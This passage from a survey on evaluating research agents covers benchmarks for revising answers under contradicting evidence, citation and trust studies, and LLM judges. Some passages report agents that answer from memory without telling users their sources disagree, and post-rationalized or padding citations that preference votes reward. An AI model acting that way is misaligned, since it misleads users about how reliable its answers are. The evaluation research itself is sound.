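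Khan and Bhuyan's attributable rate for moved citations has the same form, and here too the evaluator has to repeat each condition several times.

Agents may use different amounts of a fixed budget. Contradicting evidence can prompt an agent to search more, which may be part of a good response, so the evaluator should also report how much each copy used. A very tight budget can hide revision, because an agent that learns about Aldmere with no searches left may change its mind about the town but be unable to find the river.

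### Two frameworks called TRACE

Two unrelated evaluation frameworks share the name TRACE. Both include a score for something like adaptation, but neither measures revision in Kim and Kim's sense.

The earlier one dates from October 2025. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, evaluate agents that use tools such as calculators, image readers and web search. Their software stores each tool call and its result in an "evidence bank", and a language-model judge uses the bank to score three things:

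- Efficiency is the share of the collected evidence that the final answer needed. If an agent made four calls and three were necessary, it scores 0.75.
- Hallucination is the share of steps whose reasoning goes beyond the evidence bank. Information from the model's memory counts as hallucination even if it is true.
- Adaptivity is the share of tool failures after which the agent recognizes the failure and tries a sensible alternative.

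To cause failures, the researchers added four decoy tools, such as a "FastCalculator" with the same description as the real calculator. An agent that chose a decoy received a message that the tool was unavailable. These are the averages over four judges, with hallucination reversed so that higher is better:

| Agent | Accuracy | Efficiency | Free of hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
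| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.7% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 52.6% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Kim and colleagues describe adaptivity as directly linked to accuracy, but the two least accurate agents in this table are among the three most adaptive. The adaptivity scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini may also rest on only 22 failures each, because every judge's score for them is a multiple of 1/22. An agent could also replace broken tools perfectly and still ignore a document that contradicts its answer.

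The later framework, from February 2026, comes from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*. It has 650 research tasks, each with a known solution path. Some contain traps, which are plausible but misleading pieces of information. (The task set is called DeepResearch-Bench but is separate from the DeepResearch Bench of Du and colleagues.) An agent's robustness score falls with the average number of steps it takes to recover from a trap:

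robustness = exp(−0.1 · average steps to recover)

An agent that needs three steps on average scores 0.74. An agent counts as recovered when it retrieves text that is closer in meaning to the correct answer than anything it retrieved before. SeekBench's recovery measure instead requires good evidence or a correct answer, but this measure also has a flaw. If the Velden agent has already read that the Tessel runs through Corvane, it may reject a later page claiming that the river is the Orle and answer correctly. It still never counts as recovered if no later text is closer to the correct answer than document 3.

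One comparison used a robustness score that is higher when an agent recovers faster. The accuracy of an agent that scored 0.81 fell from 62.5% on the main tasks to 41.3% on tasks that all contained traps. The accuracy of another agent, which scored 0.65, fell by about the same amount, from 58.8% to 38.1%, so faster recovery by this measure did not protect accuracy. The trap tasks were also more complex, so the traps may not explain the whole drop.

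Because the solution paths are known, evaluators can also measure the smallest share of the path an agent must see to succeed in at least 90% of runs. An agent that could solve the Velden question only after learning the architect's name would need about a third of the path. On 50 very hard tasks, AgentFounder-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved 4% unaided, but AgentFounder needed 22% of the path on average and DeepSeek 35%. The measure can distinguish agents with equal pass rates, though it reflects how much help an agent needs more than how well it revises.

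Chen and colleagues also combine accuracy, efficiency and reasoning quality into a utility score, which is zero for a wrong answer. AgentFounder has a utility of 0.81 on the main tasks but an accuracy of 60.1%, so its correct runs would need an average utility of about 1.35. That average is hard to explain when its efficiency and reasoning quality were both around 0.9. The paper's ranking by utility may therefore be unreliable.

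### DeepStress: search results with controlled errors

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, July 2026) tests agents on documents whose quality the researchers control. It replaces the search engine with a simulator, in which a language model, Gemma-4-31B, answers each query with one page-like paragraph of about 100 words. Before each reply, the software randomly sets whether the source looks trustworthy, whether the text is relevant and whether it is factually correct, using probabilities the researchers chose. The model is given the benchmark's own evidence if the document should be correct, and is told to introduce severe errors if it should be false.

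Rousseau and colleagues tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, allowing up to 100 searches per question. They varied one property at a time and kept the other two at 100%, for a total of 33,600 runs. The table gives the results for factual correctness, with both question sets pooled. The last four columns describe the runs in which every document was false.

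| System | Right, all true | Right, half true | Right, all false | Wrong | Abstained | Out of searches | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, low effort | 72.8% | 54.5% | 23.0% | 45.2% | 31.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium | 82.8% | 66.5% | 23.8% | 44.0% | 30.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, high | 79.0% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 27.0% | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 71.0% | 55.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
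| GPT-5 mini, medium | 81.0% | 68.2% | 30.5% | 32.8% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 63.2% | 40.8% | 24.2% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 63.5% | 0% |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0% | 33.5% | 4.8% | 79.8% | 15.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Search-R1 | 80.2% | 51.0% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoRefine | 67.4% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 65.0% | 0% | 0% | 28.5% |
| ASearcher | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 0% | 42.8% |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8% | 43.9% | 11.1% | 59.1% | 0% | 2.5% | 27.3% |
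| DR-Tulu, no reasoning | 55.1% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 66.9% | 0.3% | 22.6% | 3.0% |

With true documents, Search-R1 was nearly as accurate as the best GPT-5 configurations. With false ones, it answered every question and got almost nine in ten wrong. GPT-5 mini abstained in 45% of runs at low effort, and at high effort it usually kept searching until it reached the limit. It is hard to judge whether ASearcher adapts, because it failed to give a valid answer in 42% of runs even when every document was true.

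When half the documents were false, an agent could work out which to believe by searching repeatedly. The true documents agreed with one another because they drew on the same evidence, while the generator wrote each false one separately. An agent that relied on a single document per question would score about halfway between its score with all true documents and its score with all false ones. AutoRefine and SpiqaDR scored almost exactly halfway. GPT-5 nano at high effort scored 67.0%, 16 points above its halfway mark, so it probably compared documents to some extent. It may also have benefited just from searching more, since DeepStress sets the same limit for every system but does not equalize the number of searches they make. On the real web, false claims often spread by copying, so agreement between pages would be less reliable evidence.

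Agents rejected irrelevant documents more readily than false ones. SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0% of runs when every document was irrelevant and in 15.2% when every document was false. Making true documents look like clickbait from disreputable sites had almost no effect on Search-R1, which still answered about 79% of questions correctly.

Rousseau and colleagues attribute the brittleness of the open-weight agents to reinforcement learning with narrow rewards. But these agents have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so size and general training could also explain the gap. A smaller concern is that the condition with only true documents probably included some false ones. In 13 of their 69 judgements of supposedly correct documents, human annotators found factual errors.

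### Why the HotpotQA answers survived

The pooled results hide a sharp contrast. With only false documents, the 12 systems averaged 33.75% on HotpotQA and 0.33% on BrowseComp-Plus.

The main reason is that models learn many of the Wikipedia facts HotpotQA asks about during training. Without any documents, the GPT-5 configurations answered 54% to 69% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while no system answered more than 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. When the documents were false, an agent could therefore fall back on memory for HotpotQA, but rarely for BrowseComp-Plus.

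*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) provides further evidence that BrowseComp-Plus depends on retrieval. On 366 questions where some agents found the documents containing the answer and others did not, those that found them were right 73.8% of the time and the others only 2.2%. Some of the questions can still be answered from memory, as the closed-book scores of the larger models in *LiveBrowseComp* showed. A DeepStress test of those models might leave more of their BrowseComp-Plus answers unchanged.

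False documents lowered some systems' accuracy much more than others'. Because the systems got almost no BrowseComp-Plus questions right with false documents, doubling a system's pooled score gives a good estimate of its HotpotQA score. GPT-5 mini at low effort scored 61% without documents and about 58% with false ones. Search-R1 dropped from 32% to about 21%, and AutoRefine from 25% to about 13%. These two seem to have missed many questions they would have got right by ignoring the search results. GPT-5 mini at high effort also dropped, from 69% to about 48%, but mainly because it ran out of searches.

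Memory may not explain every answer that stayed correct when the documents were false. HotpotQA includes comparison questions, some of which an agent can guess, and Search-R1 answered 73% of these without documents. The simulator's instructions also don't guarantee that the fact a question needs will be false, so a document can be full of errors and still contain the right name, particularly when the generator has accurate information about the subject. An evaluator could check this by searching the false documents for the correct answers.

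### When the agent's own answer was wrong

In the HotpotQA runs, agents were right to resist their documents. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, test the opposite case, in which the model's memory is wrong and the documents are right. They take a wrong answer that a model gave to a BrowseComp-Plus question without documents and insert it into the conversation as the model's earlier reply. They then supply passages containing the right answer and compare the result with a run that has the same passages but no earlier reply.

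Three of the four models (Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss) lost at most two points of accuracy when the earlier reply stated the wrong answer confidently, while Nemotron lost 16.1 points. When a user instead insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6. Nemotron mostly repeated the wrong answer, whereas gpt-oss more often said that it could not answer. Some of those gpt-oss replies may have been refusals to confirm a false claim, which the scoring counted as abstentions.

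Another experiment let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron run their own searches on about 25 questions. When the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. When the researchers placed the decisive passage directly in the context, accuracy was higher than with a neutral passage, by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron.

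The traces suggest that Nemotron's gain was smaller because it often failed to stop searching, not because it failed to revise its answer. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage, it searched until it reached the limit and returned no answer. When it gave an answer that the scoring program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. A final score would not have distinguished between failing to open the right page, failing to change the answer, and failing to stop, which need different repairs.

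### When to keep an answer from memory

An agent that always trusted its memory would do well on HotpotQA with false documents but fail Pagadala and colleagues' test, and an agent that always trusted its documents would do the reverse. To measure judgement, an evaluator should therefore mix cases in which the memory is right with cases in which the documents are right, so that an agent can't score well overall by always trusting the same source.

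Whether it is reasonable to keep an answer depends on how reliable the memory and the documents are. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the agent's memory has a 90% chance of being right, and each document is right 70% of the time. If one document contradicts the memory, the chance that the memory is right becomes

(0.9 · 0.3) / (0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.7) = 79%

The chance that the agent's answer is correct is 62% with two independent documents against it and 41% with three. The agent should therefore keep its answer after one contradiction and give it up after three. Pages that copy one another count as a single document. The plausibility of a document also matters. One of DeepStress's false documents describes Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer, and an agent that knows anything about Debussy has good reason to reject it.

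An agent should trust its memory less when the fact can change. It may correctly remember who held an office when its training ended but be wrong about who holds it now. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests cases where the task doesn't supply the update, so the agent has to suspect that its memory is out of date and look for the change. In these cases, the agent can fail to adapt before any document contradicts it.

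A scoring rule could treat the main cases like this:

| Situation | Response that deserves credit | Response that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sound memory, implausible or inconsistent documents | Keeps the answer, and says that it comes from memory and that the documents disagree | Adopts the false answer, or cites a document that contradicts its own answer |
| Wrong or outdated memory, reliable documents | Changes the answer and whatever depended on it | Repeats the old answer, or keeps searching and never answers |
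| No good way to tell which is right | Gives both answers or abstains | States one of them as certain |
| The user asked only what the documents say | Reports what they say, with any doubts | Replaces it with an answer from memory |

Existing rules don't make all these distinctions. The October 2025 TRACE framework would count the sound use of memory as hallucination. DeepStress's reliability-aware score gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong or malformed one. For abstaining or running out of searches, it gives

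1 − (share trustworthy · share relevant · share correct)

Abstaining earns 0.5 when half the documents are false and the other properties are at 100%, and it earns 1 when all the documents are false. This sensibly rewards caution when the evidence is bad. But with only false documents, GPT-5 mini scores about 0.92 at high effort and 0.74 at low effort, largely because the high-effort version often searched until it hit the limit, which also earns credit. A user would usually prefer to be told that the agent couldn't find a reliable answer. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that a rule could give less credit for running out of searches. Their score also gives full marks to an agent that answers correctly from memory and cites a document that contradicts its answer.

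*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether an agent notices a conflict, acts on it and tells the user about remaining uncertainty. Some of the more accurate agents noticed conflicts while working but did not mention any uncertainty when their final answer was wrong. The reporting measure covers only wrong answers. Extending it to right answers would catch an agent that answered correctly from memory without disclosing that its documents disagreed. Sun and colleagues also tried a system prompt intended to improve these behaviours. It often made agents report uncertainty more frequently but lowered their accuracy, so reporting only one of these changes would misrepresent the prompt's effect.

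## What makes an explanation useful to a reader

An explanation may not make readers better at deciding whether to believe an agent, even if it cites sound sources, describes the agent's reasoning accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. To find out whether it helps, evaluators have to give readers a task and compare how well they do it with and without the explanation, because ratings of satisfaction, trust or preference only show what readers like.

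### Tests of usefulness

One such task is to predict what the agent would do on a changed question. An explanation has simulatability if it helps readers do this. In the invented Velden Library run, the evaluator would show readers the agent's reasoning and ask what it would answer if document 2 gave Ruiz's birthplace as Aldmere, which lies on the Orle. The evaluator then makes the change, runs the agent and scores the predictions. A control group makes the same predictions from the original question and answer alone:

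gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If readers correctly predict what an agent will do 75% of the time with its explanation and 60% without it, the gain is 15 percentage points. The control group, which doesn't see the explanation, matters because people can often guess what a competent agent will do. The test should also include questions the agent gets wrong, or readers could score well by working out the right answer and ignoring the agent.

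An explanation that reads well but is unfaithful can have a negative gain. If the agent had recalled the Tessel from memory, its written reasoning would lead readers to predict "the Orle", but the agent would still answer "the Tessel".

Another task is finding errors. The evaluator mixes right and wrong answers and asks readers to mark the wrong ones. The score has to penalize readers for marking right answers by mistake, because an explanation that makes them suspicious of everything also leads them to catch more errors.

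Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. The figures below are invented and cover 100 answers, 80 of them right.

| What readers see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 76 |
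| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 78 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 79 |
| Answer with a useful explanation | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions only because most of the system's answers were right, and readers now accept almost every wrong answer too. An evaluator should therefore report separately how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Asking readers for their own answer before they see the system's also helps, since a reader who already agreed with the system did not necessarily rely on it.

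Evaluators can measure how long readers take to decide whether a source supports a claim. They also need to check whether those decisions are correct, because a careless reader can decide quickly and still be wrong.

### Citations, trust and checking

The largest controlled study covered here, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), measured trust rather than decisions. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI search in March and April 2024, on topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. They randomly assigned participants to different presentations of the same text, including one with clickable references and one without. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the average of these ratings was the trust score, on a 7-point scale.

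References raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect. For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also prepared a version with one bad reference, either a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Each person in the reference group saw three of these. The bad reference lowered trust by 0.02 points, but this was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard error, the true loss was probably at most about 0.05. Li and Aral replaced only one reference per answer, so the result doesn't show how people would react if every reference were bad.

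Two of Google's answers already contained errors. The answer about government policy to fight inflation included measures against deflation, such as higher public spending and lower taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". That title could have alerted readers to the mistake, but inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust in the answer.

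Li and Aral also tested a general description of how AI search works, including its advantages and limitations, and found no average effect on trust. Colouring passages to show their certainty reduced trust by 0.16 points. Participants didn't have to act on the answers, so the study can't show whether lower trust would have led to better decisions.

In a smaller experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*). Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five was not significant. All the citations were post-rationalized, because the software generated each answer first and then searched the web for pages that matched it.

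Some participants instead received random citations, taken from other people's questions. In the statistical model, citations added 0.39 points and random ones lost 0.27 of that, for a net gain of 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but 0.13 is not much larger than the standard error of either estimate (about 0.09). Those standard errors are probably too small, since the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

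The 0.27 penalty for random citations is also odd. Participants could tell a random citation from a valid one only by hovering over its number, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. The answers with random citations that they checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. A drop of that size on a tenth of the answers would lower the overall average by only about 0.06, so much of the penalty may reflect chance differences between the groups.

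*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) also found that people usually did not check references. They hovered over or clicked them less than 25% of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

Low rates of checking aren't always a problem, because a reader may already know the answer or have little at stake. It matters more whether people check answers that are wrong, and whether checking leads them to the right answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) let participants consult any source and recorded how many they visited and whether these were AI tools. It did not record what participants found there, so its data can't distinguish sources that corrected a mistake from sources that repeated it.

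Some evidence suggests that sources can improve decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced overreliance on incorrect answers and increased appropriate reliance on correct ones. According to the paper, junk sources or broken links would presumably not have this benefit. This is compatible with Li and Aral's result, because a link can reassure someone who never opens it even if a good source can help someone who uses it to make a decision.

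### Preferences for more or fewer citations

Developers often rank or train models using people's judgments of which of two answers is better. If people choose answers because they have many citations, developers may reward models for citing more, whether or not the citations support the claims.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected public votes on answers from models with web search between March and May 2025. Visitors to a website typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous models, and could vote for one. The data include 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models and users from 136 countries. When three experts judged a sample of 100, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, leaving out ties, so the votes were not random, though they did vary with personal taste.

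To estimate how citations relate to votes, Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two competitors into a probability of winning:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + β · d)))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two models, d is the normalized difference between their answers on some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. β was 0.21 for the number of citations and 0.33 for length.

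They then examined about 800 conversations more closely. A language model split each answer into claims with their citations and judged whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In either case, an answer with a one-unit lead on the normalized scale would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

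Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. Their data are consistent with this but correlational. Longer answers tend to contain more citations of both kinds, and users preferred longer answers. The paper does not report controlling for length in this part of the analysis. Many of the irrelevant citations also came close to supporting their claims. For example, the cited page covered a related subject, or the claim went slightly beyond its source. Even a user who opened the page might not have noticed the problem.

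Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found a different pattern in August 2026. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between two answers to scientific questions. Besides counting citations, they measured how evenly these were spread over different sources:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same paper give 0. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's lead on diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning. The same increase in its lead on the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. The evidence for the preference for diversity is thin, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 3.51 points. The interval for the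 number of citations, from −5.34 to −1.75, is much further from zero.

A second set had only 169 comparisons, by annotators with or studying for PhDs, and pointed the same way, with +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for the number of citations. These annotators also tended to reject answers in which the numbers in the text did not match the reference list. This is a defect that readers can see without opening a source. (Hou and colleagues also tested language-model judges, whose preferences differed from people's.)

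### Why the two studies might disagree

The studies may disagree partly because of what they count. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of the number of citations with diversity held constant. Suppose an answer cites four papers once each. Citing a fifth paper raises the number of citations to five, which counts against the answer, but also raises diversity from 2 to 2.32, which counts in its favor. Citing one of the four again also raises the number to five but lowers diversity to 1.92, so both changes count against the answer. Their result is therefore clearer evidence against repeated citations than against additional sources. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate the two, and they describe their measure both as the number of citations and as the number of cited sources.

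The studies also differ in how well they separate the effect of citations from the effect of other differences between answers. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved papers, and Hou and colleagues controlled for each answer's length and how much of its content the other answer lacked. In Search Arena, each model ran its own searches, so an answer with more citations may have won because it contained more information.

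Expertise is an obvious explanation, but neither study isolates its effect. Researchers may be better at noticing padding, and they had access to the cited papers, though Hou and colleagues do not report how often the annotators opened them. Format could also matter. SciArena's answers name authors and years in the text, which makes a sentence with four citations tiring to read, whereas a row of small numbers takes up little space.

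An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same answers to researchers and to the general public and varying only the citations. Ding and colleagues came closest when they randomly assigned people to one citation or five, and the number made almost no difference to trust. For now, it would be unwise to assume either that readers want more citations or that experts want fewer. Neither set of votes shows which answers led people to correct conclusions.

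### Claim-level auditability

A proposal from February 2026 would judge research agents by how easily a reader can check them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, call this claim-level auditability. They want agents to store a graph that links each claim to the passages behind it, through any intermediate reasoning. Each link would show whether one item supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. They propose four measures:

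| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the contradictions between sources that the agent reports |
| Audit effort | Average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

In the Velden run, the agent cites only document 3. If the graph linked the claim that the Tessel runs through the architect's birthplace only to that document, the claim would lack a complete path. If the agent had also found a page giving Ruiz's birthplace as Aldmere and had not mentioned it, contradiction transparency would be 0 out of 1.

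The proposal includes a worked example but no user study and no measurements of a working system. The example concerns whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate, and uses four sources and three claims. When the agent links sources directly to claims, it scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency. With explicit reasoning steps, it scores 1 on all three. The example gives no figure for audit effort. It illustrates the definitions but is not evidence that such graphs make agents more reliable or help readers.

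Some of the ideas have been tested under other names. Provenance soundness, for example, is close to citation precision, which evaluators have measured for years. Audit effort is the most distinctive measure and the least tested. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, but do not compare this count with how long people take to check the claim. One long technical paper could take longer to check than five short pages. If developers trained agents to lower the count, the agents could learn to leave out sources the reader needs.

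Like SmoothScore, contradiction transparency can't detect opposing evidence that the agent never found. The graph could also justify the agent's conclusions after the fact, although Rasheed and colleagues want it to show why the agent reached them. Such a graph could still help a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is supported, but it might mislead one trying to predict what the agent would do with different documents.

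In their conclusion, Rasheed and colleagues suggest judging an agent's work by whether a person can check it faster than redo it. This is a better standard than their requirement that verifying a claim take much less effort than generating it, which, taken literally, is too strict for an agent that writes a report in minutes. An evaluator could test whether checking is faster by giving some experts the report and its graph and others only the question, then comparing how long each group takes to reach a correct conclusion.

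### Short explanations and complete ones

Shortening an explanation that takes too long to check may remove information the reader needs. The Velden agent's answer, with its one citation, takes a few seconds to read but does not show how the agent got from the library to Corvane. The full trace shows this, but on a longer task it would also include dozens of failed searches and repeated pages. In Du and colleagues' tests, Gemini's reports averaged 111 citations that supported their claims. Checking that many at two minutes each would take almost four hours.

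Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, argue that agents should concentrate citations on the most important information. They cite older research suggesting that too many citations can reduce satisfaction, slow readers down and make their decisions less accurate, but they did not test this themselves. In their study, 402 people compared pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose which one should have a citation. People chose medical statements over every other category, between 57% and 76% of the time, and chose sentences with numbers 62% of the time. These results are a reasonable guide to where people want citations, but citing other sentences might prevent more mistakes.

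Shortening an explanation can also make it more misleading, because qualifications are easy to cut and a conclusion without them may be stronger than its sources support. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave models the full sources and told them to state each result's conditions, the reports overclaimed less but became longer. Removing awkward passages can hide errors too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* identifies inconsistencies within an explanation as one sign that an answer may be unreliable. A second model that tidies up the reasoning for the user could remove that sign without correcting the error.

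The details that an explanation can safely omit depend on the reader's task. A reader who wants to check one claim needs the passage that supports it and little else. A reader who wants to predict how the agent would respond to a change needs the chain of facts that the answer depends on, and one who is looking for errors may need the evidence that the agent rejected.

A common compromise is to give a short answer and link to the details. This works for details that only some readers need, such as the list of searches. Anything that should change the reader's decision belongs in the short answer, because most readers will not open the link. For example, if sources disagree about whether Ruiz was born in Aldmere, the short answer should say that the river is the Tessel or the Orle, depending on which source is right.

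## Whether language models can grade reasoning and explanations

Many of the results so far depend on a language-model judge to decide whether a page supports a claim, a reasoning step follows, or a trace admits to using a hint. Evaluators therefore test the judges too, a practice called meta-evaluation, ideally on cases where the correct verdict is already known.

### Scoring alone, in pairs and against a rubric

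*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three judging formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one output and gives it a mark, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. In listwise ranking, it orders several outputs by quality.

Suppose two reports on the invented Velden Library are identical, except that one gives the opening year as 1994 and the other as 1996. A judge that scores each report alone may well give both an 8, while one that reads them together can at least see that the dates differ and look up the year in document 1. But a pairwise comparison doesn't show whether the better report is good. The judge may also favour whichever report comes first, so evaluators usually run the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

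Any of these formats can include a rubric, which often helps, though how much depends on the reports and the judge. Chen and colleagues had judges score long research reports one at a time, then checked whether the scores put pairs of reports in the same order as experts did. On reports from DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on 47% of pairs without a rubric and 71% with one. On reports that the researchers collected themselves, adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement only from 36% to 44% and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by about one percentage point.

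### Who writes the criteria

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks without any drafts from a language model. One person proposed a task and its criteria, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. The paper calls these people experts, by which it means people with a strong science or engineering background who are skilled at designing tasks. They chose familiar topics but were not necessarily specialists in them.

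Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. The judge decides whether the report meets the criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0):

score = Σ (weight · verdict) / Σ (positive weights)

One task is to assess whether social media has done society more good than harm. In the paper's example, a report earns all 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and none of the 3 points for discussing regulation. The judge also finds that it partly meets a criterion with a 4-point penalty for sweeping claims without citations, so it loses 2 points. Its score on these three criteria is (5 + 0 − 2) / (5 + 3) = 37.5%. If the judge may answer only yes or no, "partly" becomes "no", so the penalty disappears and the score rises to 62.5%. Across the benchmark, however, the yes-or-no rule lowered scores because it also removed partial credit for good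 features.

Sharma and colleagues compared three judges with human annotators using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous. But if all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5 with two and 0.33 with three, so most of the drop could come from adding a category.

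The wording of the criteria had a clearer effect. When a language model expanded and rephrased them, agreement on two verdicts fell by about 20 points to between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. Short examples written by people raised agreement by one to three points.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built *DeepResearch Bench II* from 132 review articles by specialists. A language model turned each article into a task with yes-or-no criteria. It then graded the article against those criteria and started again if the article failed more than 10% of those on information or analysis. People removed faulty criteria, and subject specialists spent more than 400 hours revising the rest, or about two and a half minutes for each of the final 9,430. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or over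 an hour per criterion, although this includes work on the tasks themselves. A later leaderboard, Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, describes the criteria as expert-written but omits the model's role.

The two benchmarks address different weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues worry that people who review a model's draft will tend to keep its framing. Li and colleagues point out that many human-written criteria name only a topic, so the judge needs its own knowledge to spot a false answer. For example, any plausible reason would satisfy the criterion that a report "gave reasons" for the loss of labour in small cities. Li and colleagues' version specifies the reason given in the source article, a mismatch in the structure of jobs. A judge can check this without knowing the subject, but a report with a different and equally defensible explanation would fail.

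On the second benchmark, the best agent in January 2026 scored 45.4% overall. It met 89% of the criteria for presentation but only 40% of those for finding the right information, so a judge that graded only how well a report reads would have missed most of what the agents left out. Mercor has since listed a top score of 56.1% on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark.

### REFLECT: one planted error

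A rubric tells the judge what to look for, but the judge still has to notice when something is wrong. *Time to REFLECT*, published in May 2026, tests this with pairs of traces or reports that differ in one place:

1. The researchers take a trace or report from a capable agent and choose one step or passage to change.
2. They check that this passage doesn't already contain the type of error they want to insert. Other errors elsewhere matter less, because both versions will share them.
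3. A language model rewrites the passage to introduce the error. The text has to stay fluent, and everything else remains the same.
4. Two annotators confirm that the new version contains the error and the original doesn't. They agreed with a kappa of 0.86.
5. The judge scores each version separately. It passes only if it gives the original a higher score.

In one report, the edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound. In another, it swapped two citation numbers. In one trace, an agent that had planned to look up a second dark-matter experiment instead searched again for the one it had already covered.

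The researchers tested 14 judges. These are the best results when the judge scored the whole trace or report:

| Where the error is | Cases | Best judge | Original scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

The results look like coin-tossing, but 50% is not the chance level here, because equal scores count as failures. In the main test of traces, the judge gives a whole number from 1 to 5 for each of four qualities, so two nearly identical traces can easily get the same average. For a judge whose scores are random,

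pass rate = (1 − share of ties) / 2

With ties in 60% of cases, guessing would give a pass rate of only 20%.

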